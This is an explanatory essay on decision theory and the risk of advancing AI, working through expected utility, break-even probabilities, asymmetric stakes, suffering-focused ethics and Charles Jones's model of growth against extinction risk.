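# Better-than-even gambles on technology with equal gains and losses, and the case for advancing AI

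## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

A symmetric gamble has one good and one bad possible outcome, and the good one is as much better than declining as the bad one is worse. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the rule is to accept such a gamble when the good outcome is more likely than not. Some people extend this rule to technology, concluding that the world should go ahead with a new technology if it could do as much good as harm and the good is more likely. The rule matters for advanced AI because many of the people building it expect enormous benefits but also take seriously the chance that it ends in human extinction.

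On 27 February 2023, a user called Noosphere89 posted a compact version of the argument, *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive*, on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Capabilities work is research that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Two hypotheses about how AI systems learn had led Noosphere89 to estimate a 50–70% chance of alignment "by default", meaning that AI systems would pursue the goals their makers or users intend without any special effort to make them do so. Noosphere89 put the risk from AI at only 0.1–10% and concluded that capabilities work had positive expected value. Noosphere89 later edited the post to say that the 50–70% figure had been overconfident.

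One commenter granted the estimate for the sake of argument but still could not see how the conclusion followed. The commenter argued that a patient would not stop fighting a disease on hearing that it had a 50–70% chance of clearing up by itself and would otherwise kill them. The commenter also denied that the stakes were equal, since getting aligned AI a year sooner gains only a year. Noosphere89 replied with the case of a genetic upgrade that has a 70% chance of giving its recipient +1,000 utils (units of utility, a measure of how good an outcome is) and a 30% chance of giving −1,000. The average result is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = +400, so the person should take it. Noosphere89 concluded that an activity is worth doing whenever the probability of a good outcome is above 50% and the possible gains and losses are equal. Noosphere89 considered human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that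 greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) "just a larger version of the thought experiment".

The two medical stories differ in their options as well as their numbers. The patient has a third option, treatment, while the upgrade can only be accepted or refused. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which story is the better analogy. Another participant in the thread, whose writing had helped change Noosphere89's mind, thought deceptive AI very unlikely but still considered work on making AI safer a better bet than accelerating it. Noosphere89 replied that the post had claimed only a positive expected value for capabilities work, which means that the work is better than doing nothing but not necessarily better than the alternatives.

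### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Cold Takes' *Expected Value*, an introductory blog post, uses the example of a scratch-off lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The ticket's expected value is about 75 cents, although no ticket pays that amount, and ten of those cents come from the one-in-a-million chance of $100,000.

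Someone who buys the same ticket for 50 cents loses four times in five but still makes about 35 cents a ticket on average. Knowing that a gamble is "more likely good than bad" is therefore enough to judge it only when the possible gain and loss are the same size.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the calculation to letters between Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat about how to divide the pot when a game of chance stops early. She also explains why money turned out to be the wrong thing to average. Someone who needs their last dollar for food shouldn't stake it on an even chance of $2. Most people would rather have $100 than an even chance of $50 or $150, which doesn't seem irrational. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the utility of a person's wealth instead of the wealth itself.

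Expected utility uses the same probabilities but replaces money with utility, a scale built so that a rational chooser prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Cold Takes uses insurance to show the difference. A person may sensibly pay $5,000 a year to insure against a chance of well under 1% of needing $100,000 for medical treatment. The policy loses money on average, but a dollar is more useful to someone who has just developed an expensive illness.

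The traditional reason to follow averages is repetition. Someone who scratches a billion independent tickets will win very nearly $850 million. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, calls this the "quick argument" and finds it too weak. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The second option saves ten lives on average, but a person who faces the choice only once will probably save nobody by taking it, and the long-run average gives that person no reason to accept the loss. The first superintelligence will be created only once, so the case for averaging there has to rest on something else. Buchak reports that decision theorists now mostly defend averaging by arguing from basic conditions that consistent preferences ought to meet.

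### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
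- Continuity: for anything that ranks between a better and a worse outcome, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: replacing one part of a lottery with something better, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called the person's utility for it, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

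Utilities come from a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The scale runs from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff. Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the person likes exactly as much as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 75%, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

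Carlsmith sketches a proof that applies this move to every outcome and shows that averaging follows. In the holiday case, a ticket might give an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. The person likes Bangkok exactly as much as a 75% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so by independence that gamble can replace Bangkok in the ticket. The ticket then gives a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so its utility is 0.375, the average of Bangkok's 0.75 and Amsterdam's 0.

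Because the scale comes from choices among lotteries, its numbers already include the chooser's attitude to risk. A traveller who dreads ending up in Amsterdam will demand a high chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, so Bangkok will score high. Similarly, someone who prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150 has a utility for $100 above the midpoint of their utilities for $50 and $150. So a person who agrees that the genetic upgrade is worth +1,000 or −1,000 in these units can't then refuse it as too risky when the chance of gain is 70%. If they do refuse, the numbers were wrong, and for them the loss was more than two and a third times the size of the gain.

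Continuity is the condition that people balk at when the bad outcome is death. It implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking for a modest reward. Many people feel that they would not risk their life for $10, however small the chance of death. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a minuscule chance of being killed by a car. Someone can still hold that no benefit justifies even the smallest chance of extinction, but that view rejects continuity, so the formula in the next few paragraphs does not apply to it.

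The theorem also has limits that matter when a gamble affects more than one person. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. A utility of "+1,000" therefore means nothing without a stated baseline. We also can't weigh one person's gain against another's loss using these numbers without further assumptions. For example, two people can rank the holidays identically, down to the same 75%, even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

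### The break-even probability

Gains and losses need a point to count from. The comparison option is what happens if the chooser declines the gamble. Call its utility c. The good outcome has utility c + G and the bad one c − L, where G is the gain and L the loss, both positive. If the good outcome has probability p, the expected utility of accepting is

p(c + G) + (1 − p)(c − L) = c + pG − (1 − p)L.

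Declining gives c. Accepting is better when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, and a line of rearrangement turns that condition into

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of success at which accepting and declining the gamble are equally good. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability | Highest tolerable chance of the bad outcome |
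|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the gain | 67% | 33% |
| Ten times the gain | 91% | 9% |
| A hundred times the gain | 99% | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the advantage of accepting over declining is (2p − 1)G, where p is the probability of the gain and G is its size. For the genetic upgrade in the original example, this is 0.4 × 1,000 = +400. Multiplying both stakes by a million makes the advantage a million times larger but leaves the threshold for accepting at 50%. The same reasoning therefore applies to a larger version of this private medical choice, provided the gain and the loss grow by the same factor.

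The threshold rises quickly when the loss is larger than the gain. Readers who accept the arithmetic can still reach very different conclusions, depending on which figure in *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* they use for p, the chance of success. At 70%, the gamble turns bad once the loss exceeds about 2.3 times the gain. At 50%, the bottom of the same range, its expected value is zero even if the gain and loss are equal. A 10% chance of catastrophe, the top of the post's range for AI risk, would leave a 90% chance of success, and the gamble would break even at a loss nine times the gain. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it would break even at a loss 999 times the gain.

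Changing the alternative to a gamble can reverse the verdict even when the odds stay the same. Suppose the upgrade's +1,000 and −1,000 are measured against life without it, and a clinic will offer a safer version next year that is worth a certain +500. Compared with waiting, success today gains only 500 and failure loses 1,500. The break-even probability is now 75%, so a 70% chance of success is no longer enough. At 70%, going ahead now has an expected utility of +400, compared with +500 for waiting.

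Real technologies have more than two possible results, but the formula still holds if G is the average gain across all outcomes better than the comparison option, weighted by their probabilities, and L is the average loss across all worse ones, weighted the same way. The stakes are equal when these two averages are equal. A technology whose typical success matches its typical failure may still have unequal stakes if a few of the failures are enormous.

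### From theorem to real choice

The principle about better-than-even odds is true given its terms, and it is the first row of the table. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale it is close to a tautology, as the holidays show. If Bangkok is the comparison option, Cardiff is a gain of 0.25 and Amsterdam a loss of 0.75. The formula then gives a break-even probability of 75%, the same figure that was used to set Bangkok's utility. On this scale, saying that two outcomes are equally far from the comparison option means that the chooser would be indifferent at even odds. Nobody can therefore first establish that the stakes of AI are symmetric in this sense and then use that to work out how to bet, because the symmetry consists in the chooser's indifference to the bet at even odds.

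A defender can avoid the circle by taking "utils" to measure something that exists independently of preferences, such as well-being or years of healthy life. Buchak distinguishes philosophers who think preferences define utility from those who think preferences reveal an independent quantity, perhaps the strength of a person's desires. If utility is an independent quantity, one can ask whether a flourishing future is as good as extinction is bad and hope for an informative answer. But the theorem no longer guarantees that a rational person maximises the average of that quantity. Someone could satisfy all four conditions and still refuse a 60% chance of doubling everyone's healthy years against a 40% chance of losing them all. The defender would need a separate argument for averaging well-being itself rather than some curved function of it. Carlsmith finds the theorems fairly compelling taken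 together, but acknowledges that expected utility theory makes a person's choices consistent with one another and gives no guidance about what is "worth it".

A critic of the argument can accept the multiplication, because the dispute is over whether the choice to advance AI meets the seven conditions that the multiplication requires.

1. The good and bad outcomes are equal in size. The commenter with the disease example denied this outright.

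2. There are no diminishing returns in whatever the gains and losses count. If each further unit of wealth or lifespan adds less utility than the one before, equal amounts won and lost are unequal stakes.

3. Maximising expected utility is the correct rule. Some philosophers, Buchak among them, have worked out alternatives that let a chooser give bad outcomes more weight than their probability.

4. The gamble happens once. A run of favourable gambles, each with everything at stake, is a different proposition from a single one, since one failure ends the run.

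5. Nothing on offer beats both accepting and declining. Waiting is the obvious rival, and how it compares depends partly on whether the interests of people now alive are the only ones that count.

6. The probability is sound. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes choices under risk as those where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, or at least thinks it suitable to act as if she did. The upgrade has a stated 70%. For AI there is only somebody's estimate. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to cover a chooser's own degrees of belief, but his conditions require those beliefs to be coherent, and a coherent belief can be badly wrong.

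7. The chooser has the right to choose. A patient who accepts the upgrade bears the loss if it fails. A laboratory that speeds up AI also stakes the lives of people who never agreed to the bet, and whose utilities the theorem gives no way of adding to its own.

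## When a good and a bad outcome are equal in size

The argument in *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* depends on the good and bad results of AI being equally large, and Noosphere89 called AI "a symmetric technology" when a commenter objected. Comparing a flourishing future with extinction isn't enough to check that claim, because the size of a gain or a loss is its distance from a third outcome, the comparison option. Changing the comparison option changes both distances.

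### Where to put the zero

The utilities in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are on an interval scale, which means that both the zero and the unit are conventions. The textbook chapter *Preference* explains such scales using temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length, by contrast, has a real zero, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

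An online post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, shows how easily people forget a third outcome. Someone assigns 3 to vanilla ice cream, 8 to chocolate and, implicitly, 0 to no ice cream. They therefore prefer an even chance of chocolate or nothing, worth 4, to certain vanilla. Adding 4 to every utility preserves this preference, because vanilla is then worth 7 and the gamble, an even chance of 12 or 4, is worth 8. If we forget to raise the utility of no ice cream from 0 to 4, we value the gamble at only 6 and wrongly conclude that vanilla is better. One commenter recommended never trusting intuitions about utility without considering three outcomes, and then comparing only ratios of differences in utility. For example, going from nothing to chocolate is 2.67 times as large an improvement as going from nothing to vanilla, both before and after adding 4.

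We also can't tell from preferences whether an outcome is good in itself. To judge whether a future is worth having, we need a zero point that isn't arbitrary. Philosophers who compare populations often set zero at the borderline between lives worth living and lives not worth living.

### The value of never building it

Let extinction be worth 0, the future without the technology S, and the good future V. Zero suits extinction if we count only the difference that human-originating life makes to the universe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, measure the value of the future this way. If the technology leads to the good future with probability p and otherwise to extinction, its expected value is

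pV + (1 − p) × 0 = pV.

Never building it gives S, so the gamble is better when

p > S/V.

The gain here is V − S and the loss is S, so they are equal only when V is twice S. The table sets S at 100 and varies V, the value of the good future.

| S/V | Value of the good future | Gain | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
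| 0.9 | 111 | 11 | 100 | 90% |

Someone who puts S/V at 0.1 thinks that without advanced AI, humanity would get only a tenth of what it could have had. They should accept even an 80% chance of extinction, because a 20% chance of 1,000 is worth 200, which is more than the 100 they expect without AI. Someone who puts S/V at 0.9 thinks humanity would get nine-tenths of the value anyway, and should refuse at a 15% chance of extinction. These two people could agree completely about how AI systems work and how likely they are to go wrong.

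Calling the stakes symmetric means setting S/V at 0.5, which is a precise claim about two futures nobody has seen. Noosphere89 gave no argument for a factor of two, and it's hard to see what one would look like.

MacAskill and Assadi report that, in straw polls about a similar choice in their own lives, people generally reject a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Taken at face value, this means they think such a life is worth at most twice the life they expect to have. But they may simply not want to die, and people's feelings about their own death are an uncertain guide to the value of civilisations.

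S is also an average. Suppose that humanity without AI would be worth 100 if it survived, but has a 20% chance of destroying itself by other means. S is then 80, and if the good future is still worth 200, the break-even probability falls from 50% to 40%. V arguably needs the same adjustment, since a civilisation with superintelligence could also destroy itself later. S is the right comparison only if the alternative is never to build AI. If the alternative is to build it more slowly, the comparison should be with the value of that future.

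### Probably good and good on average

A technology that will probably turn out well can still have a bad average result. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 20. Its average result is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05, so it is a bad bet. The break-even probability is 20/21, or about 95.2%, so an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the forecast could reverse the verdict.

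A project can also have a positive average when it is more likely to do harm than good. Suppose a project has ten equally likely outcomes, of which six lose 1, three change nothing and one gains 7. The average is (7 − 6)/10 = +0.1, although the project is six times as likely to do harm as to do good. Many people would prefer a project with the same average and no chance of harm. A common defence of averaging is that when many people run independent projects of this kind, the occasional large success outweighs the failures. But this takes many projects, since if ten people each try one, there is a 35% chance that none of them gets the large gain. If the projects share a mistaken assumption, they may all fail together.

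Both verdicts depend on the rare outcome, which is usually the one people know least about. The project's average falls to zero if the large gain is 6 instead of 7, and the technology breaks even if the rare loss is 19 instead of 20. A prediction that AI will "probably go well" is therefore little help in judging whether advancing it is a good gamble without an estimate of how bad the unlikely failures would be.

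### Failures other than extinction

Advanced AI could go badly without causing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi use "existential catastrophe" to mean any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One of their examples is a global dictatorship that never ends. In another, a misaligned superintelligence takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as humans have conserved giant pandas. A future with suffering on an enormous scale would be worse than either.

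Some people expect failure to be milder. Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that unaligned AIs with legal rights may well benefit humans by trading with them, so a future run by such AIs could still have value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew models the choice with four possible futures.

To allow for all this, let B be the value of the bad outcome. The gamble beats never building when pV + (1 − p)B is larger than S, which gives

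p > (S − B) / (V − B).

If the future without AI is worth 100 and the good future is worth 200, extinction would lose as much as success would gain. Other kinds of failure change the break-even probability a lot.

| Bad outcome | Value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| A future with some value | +50 | 33% |
| Extinction | 0 | 50% |
| Suffering as bad as the good future is good | −200 | 75% |
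| Suffering ten times as bad | −2,000 | 95% |

If failure could take several forms, B is their average value, weighted by probability. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 would be extinction, worth 0, and the other would be a future worth −20,000, a hundred times as bad as the good outcome is good. The average is −200, so the break-even probability is 75%, the same as if every failure were worth −200. Even someone who thinks a future of vast suffering is very unlikely therefore has to estimate how bad it would be.

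### Whether suffering can outweigh happiness

Gains and losses from building AI are measured against the future without it, so the gamble can be asymmetric even if the worst future is as bad as the best is good. Suppose the best future is worth +200, the worst −200, and extinction zero. The possible gain and loss are equal only if a future without AI is also worth zero, which would make it no better than extinction. If that future is worth 100, success gains 100 and failure loses 300.

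Even the weaker claim, that happiness and suffering can reach equal extremes, is disputed. Much of the argument concerns minds that nobody has built yet. "Hedonium" means matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of energy, and "dolorium" means the equivalent for pain. Shulman (2012) argued in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that hedonium and dolorium would be equally efficient.

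Human experience seems to count against this, since it is much easier to cause a person extreme pain than extreme joy. MacAskill and Assadi think that evolution explains the difference. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing could improve those chances by as much in the same time. Natural selection therefore favored the capacity for extreme pain more than the capacity for extreme pleasure. Minds with a different history might feel joy at least as great as their suffering.

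That explanation weakens the evidence from human life but doesn't show that the extremes are equal. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, accepted that future beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can, but disputed the symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a more radical possibility, that there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment if we are mainly moved by the wish to satisfy bothersome needs and desires. Some Epicureans held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Anyone who took this literally would have to rate the best possible future no higher than extinction, which is also free of pain.

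Part of the disagreement is over units. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) writes that utility has no natural unit, and so sets one unit of suffering equal to one unit of happiness. This leaves open how many units of each the future will contain and how much energy it takes to make them. Anthis reports that when people imagine extremes, by asking themselves how many days of intense pleasure they would trade for intense pain, the bad extremes tend to seem larger. If dolorium were a hundred times as potent as hedonium, the worst future might be worth −20,000 and a good future 200. If every failure were that bad, the break-even probability would be 99.5%.

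Another argument is that suffering is simpler than happiness, because a good life needs many things to go right and can be spoiled if any one of them goes wrong. If this is true, it makes bad futures more likely without making the worst of them worse.

To explore how bad the worst futures could get, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that the solar system is about to fill with a huge number of beings living very long lives of excruciating pain. A decision-maker could use a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10%. They find this at least fairly plausible. But a utopia ten times as large doesn't seem to them anything like ten times as good.

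Suppose that goodness has a ceiling, that badness has no floor, and that one happy, flourishing civilisation of a hundred billion people is already near the ceiling. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. The worst future, with every reachable star system given over to suffering, would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any chance of it above about one in 10²² would make human survival bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a problem for the view that goodness has a low ceiling. It seems more likely that one of the two intuitions, that goodness has a ceiling or that badness has no floor, is wrong than that such a tiny risk makes survival bad on average.

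In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives an even stronger conclusion from premises many people would accept. One premise is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that adding happy lives to the world, however many and however happy, makes it worse if we also add enough lives not worth living, even if those are only slightly bad. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive, and that people who exist either way don't affect the rankings.

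The argument starts with the assumption that one tortured life is no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. If we add lives to both sides, two tortured lives are no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion are no worse than ten trillion. Continuing this way eventually contradicts the premise about agony, and the same is true for any other number in place of a thousand. One tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Since some number of slightly bad lives outweighs all the happy ones, a single tortured life outweighs any number of happy lives, however good they are.

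Mogensen does not say that we should accept this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life. A defender could set the threshold for a tortured life so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. The conclusion is also only about which outcomes are better, not about what anyone ought to do, and there may be other reasons to preserve humanity. Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny the premise about happy lives and hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lives that are only barely not worth living. That view is uncomfortable, but probably less so than accepting the conclusion.

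People sometimes cite Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" to support the idea that nothing can make up for extreme suffering. In the story, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen suspects that readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness no longer depends on her misery, though rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness can't justify letting her suffering continue.

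For someone who accepts that one tortured life outweighs everything good, there is no ordinary break-even probability. They reject continuity, the condition that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking. They would judge AI by whether it makes tortured lives more or less likely, and the happiness it could bring would matter at most as a tie-breaker.

### Whether human expansion would be good

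Most arguments about the AI gamble start from the assumption that V, the value of the future after success, is large and positive. Anthis, a co-founder of the research group Sentience Institute, thinks people have scrutinised this assumption far too little, and lists arguments for and against a positive expected value if humanity survives and spreads through space. One argument in favour is that people have greatly reduced violence, disease and poverty, especially since the Enlightenment. Another is that people arguably get more of what they intend as technology improves, and they seem to intend good more often than harm. A third is that cooperation tends to benefit those who cooperate.

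On the other side, Anthis considers factory farming and the suffering of wild animals the two largest sources of disvalue today. Future societies may contain huge numbers of small digital minds with no power to protect themselves, and humans have so far shown very little concern for minds like that. Someone might also threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival to extract resources.

The same facts can support opposite conclusions. Animal suffering on farms looks like a by-product that nobody wanted, which suggests that people will end it as they gain more control over the world. But people could already end it and choose not to, which suggests that more control may not be enough.

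Anthis gave each argument a subjective weight and combined the estimates using different methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative about 40% and weakly positive about 30%. It was almost never highly positive. These figures describe how the total varies with the method and the weights, so they don't mean that the future has a 70% chance of being bad. The arguments also overlap, so they are easy to double count, and Anthis advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* for a debate week in March 2025 was a little more hopeful, judging the value of a surviving civilisation positive, "but not robustly so", mainly because spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than spreading there at all.

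Sometimes whether a future is good or bad depends on exactly where we draw the line for a life worth living. Anthis imagines an unaligned AI that fills the universe with minds whose lives contain a little pleasure, on the level of "muzak and potatoes", and a little boredom. Moving the line slightly would turn this future from very good to very bad, because the change applies to an enormous number of minds.

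Suppose that failure means extinction, which is worth 0, and the future without AI is worth 100. Success has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +400 and a 30% chance of one worth −400, so its expected value, V, is 160. The break-even probability of success is 62.5%, compared with 25% if success always led to +400. If the chance of the better future drops to 60%, V is only 80, and building AI is worse than not building it even if alignment is certain to succeed.

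The result is different if the future would also be bad on average without AI. S is then below zero, so extinction is better than S. As long as V is higher than S, the gamble is better at any odds than never building AI, though few advocates of AI would want to defend it on these grounds.

Anthis doubts that uncertainty about whether the future will be good or bad favours caution about extinction. Survivors could still change course, but Anthis argues that this option is valuable only if later generations use it well, and whether they would is the point in dispute. A civilisation that has begun to spread through space with self-replicating probes would also be hard to call back.

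### How much surviving futures differ

The two-outcome gamble treats every success as equally good. Maxipok, a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, rests on a similar simplification. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi think the rule would make sense if likely futures fell into two tight clusters, one near zero value and one near some very high value. They call that assumption Dichotomy and reject it.

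Their counterexample is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Let K be the average value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and P the probability of avoiding it. The change in value is then

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

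If K starts at 100, world government gains 1 from the better odds and loses 5 from the worse future, a net loss of 4. Under maxipok, it is still the right choice. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation decent enough to survive will eventually work out what is good and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep his existing goals.

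Another argument is that a near-best future is easy to reach because value has a ceiling. This would raise S/V a lot. Suppose that total well-being is 1 without AI and 10 with it. If value is proportional to well-being, the break-even probability is 10%. If value instead follows a curve that flattens out, such as the hyperbolic tangent, the two futures are worth 0.76 and almost 1, and the break-even probability is 76%. But the curve applies to all the well-being in the universe. If there are a great many aliens, humanity's share covers such a short stretch of the curve that it is almost straight, and the break-even probability falls back towards 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the lives of aliens should affect what we ought to do today.

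A third possibility is that the best uses of resources are better than nearly all other likely uses, perhaps by a factor of more than a thousand. The evidence is thin and mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure behaves similarly.

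If the best uses are that much better, a future without AI may be worth almost nothing by comparison, and S/V would be tiny if success led to those uses. An AI that faithfully carries out its makers' wishes will produce the best possible future only if its makers want that, and different groups may divide up the stars and use them in different ways. Suppose an ideal future is worth 1,000 and the future without AI 100. If success always brought the ideal future, the break-even probability would be 10%. If success on average puts only a fifth of all resources to the best uses, and the rest produce next to nothing, V is 200 and the break-even probability is 50%.

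The division of resources could last. MacAskill and Assadi consider it at least as likely as extinction that some values, institutions or distribution of power will become effectively permanent this century, perhaps because AI systems enforce them or because star systems are easy to defend. People can therefore improve the gamble by making the good future better, even if the odds of disaster stay the same. With a 60% chance of success, a good future worth 200 and failure worth 0, building AI has an expected value of 120. Raising the chance of success to 75% would increase that to 150, and so would raising the value of the good future to 250.

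## Diminishing returns and how much risk a richer future is worth

Much of what people hope to gain from AI is wealth, but winning a sum of money usually adds less utility than losing the same sum takes away. Suppose someone who lives on $40,000 a year can take a gamble that will permanently either raise their income to $60,000 or cut it to $20,000. The gain and the loss are equal in dollars, but the loss would probably matter more because it would take away money that pays for things like rent and food.

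Economists often describe this effect, diminishing marginal utility, with a single number, γ (gamma). When a person's income doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If γ is 0, utility is linear and every dollar is worth the same. The table shows how γ affects the gamble on half of one's income.

| Utility | Gain from half as much again | Loss from half as much | Break-even probability |
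|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 0.41 | 0.69 | 63% |
| γ = 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 75% |
| γ = 3 | 0.28 | 1.50 | 84% |

A 60% chance of success is good enough only in the first row. With logarithmic ("log") utility, doubling an income does as much good as halving it does harm, so a person who risks $20,000 of a $40,000 income at even odds should ask for a possible gain of $40,000.

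### Utility with a ceiling

The table uses a family of formulas called constant relative risk aversion utility. "Relative" means that the verdict depends on the fraction of income at stake, so someone who refuses to gamble half of $40,000 would also refuse to gamble half of $400,000 at the same odds. If c is a person's consumption, their utility is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1.

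The constant ū cancels out of a gamble over income because it is part of every outcome, but it matters when one of the outcomes is death.

When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. The same is true for any γ above 1, and economists call such a utility function bounded. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, although log utility rises very slowly.

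A ceiling on utility can make a loss impossible to offset at even odds, however large the possible gain. With γ at 2, losing half of one's income costs 1 unit of utility, and infinite income would add 1 unit, so an even chance of the two is no better than keeping one's current income. With γ at 3, losing half costs 1.5 units and infinite income would add only 0.5, so the gamble needs a 75% chance of success to break even.

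### Ten per cent growth at a yearly risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used these formulas in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) to ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version (Jones 2024).

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, then chooses ū to match the value that Americans place on their lives. A typical estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times average consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and the ceiling on utility is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. So if γ is 2, a year of infinite wealth is only a sixth better than a year as an average American.

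In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year for as long as people run it, and each year of running it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones describes the risk figures he uses as "completely made up". An imaginary planner, who wants the highest expected total of everyone's utility, chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the higher consumption forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

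e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT)),

where δ is the yearly risk and g is the growth rate. The first factor is the chance of survival, and the second is the utility of a survivor's consumption. The size of the population and the rate at which the planner discounts the future multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% (g) but brings a 1% chance (δ) of losing everything. The gain and the risk balance when a year of life is worth g/δ, or ten, times a year's consumption, and the planner should stop at that point. Today a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the planner should start. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and how quickly this happens depends on γ.

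With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption is about 55 times today's level. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
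| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The one-in-three risk in the first row is the level at which running the AI for longer stops being worthwhile. The planner could accept a higher risk, up to 40%, if offering people a single gamble on the same gain, because consumption 55 times as high has a utility of 10, against 6 today.

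If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5. Life is already worth six times consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on, for any γ in the table. The tipping point is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. With log utility, the planner should run the AI for forty years if the risk is 1% and never if it is 2%, but nobody can currently estimate the risk from AI well enough to tell the two apart.

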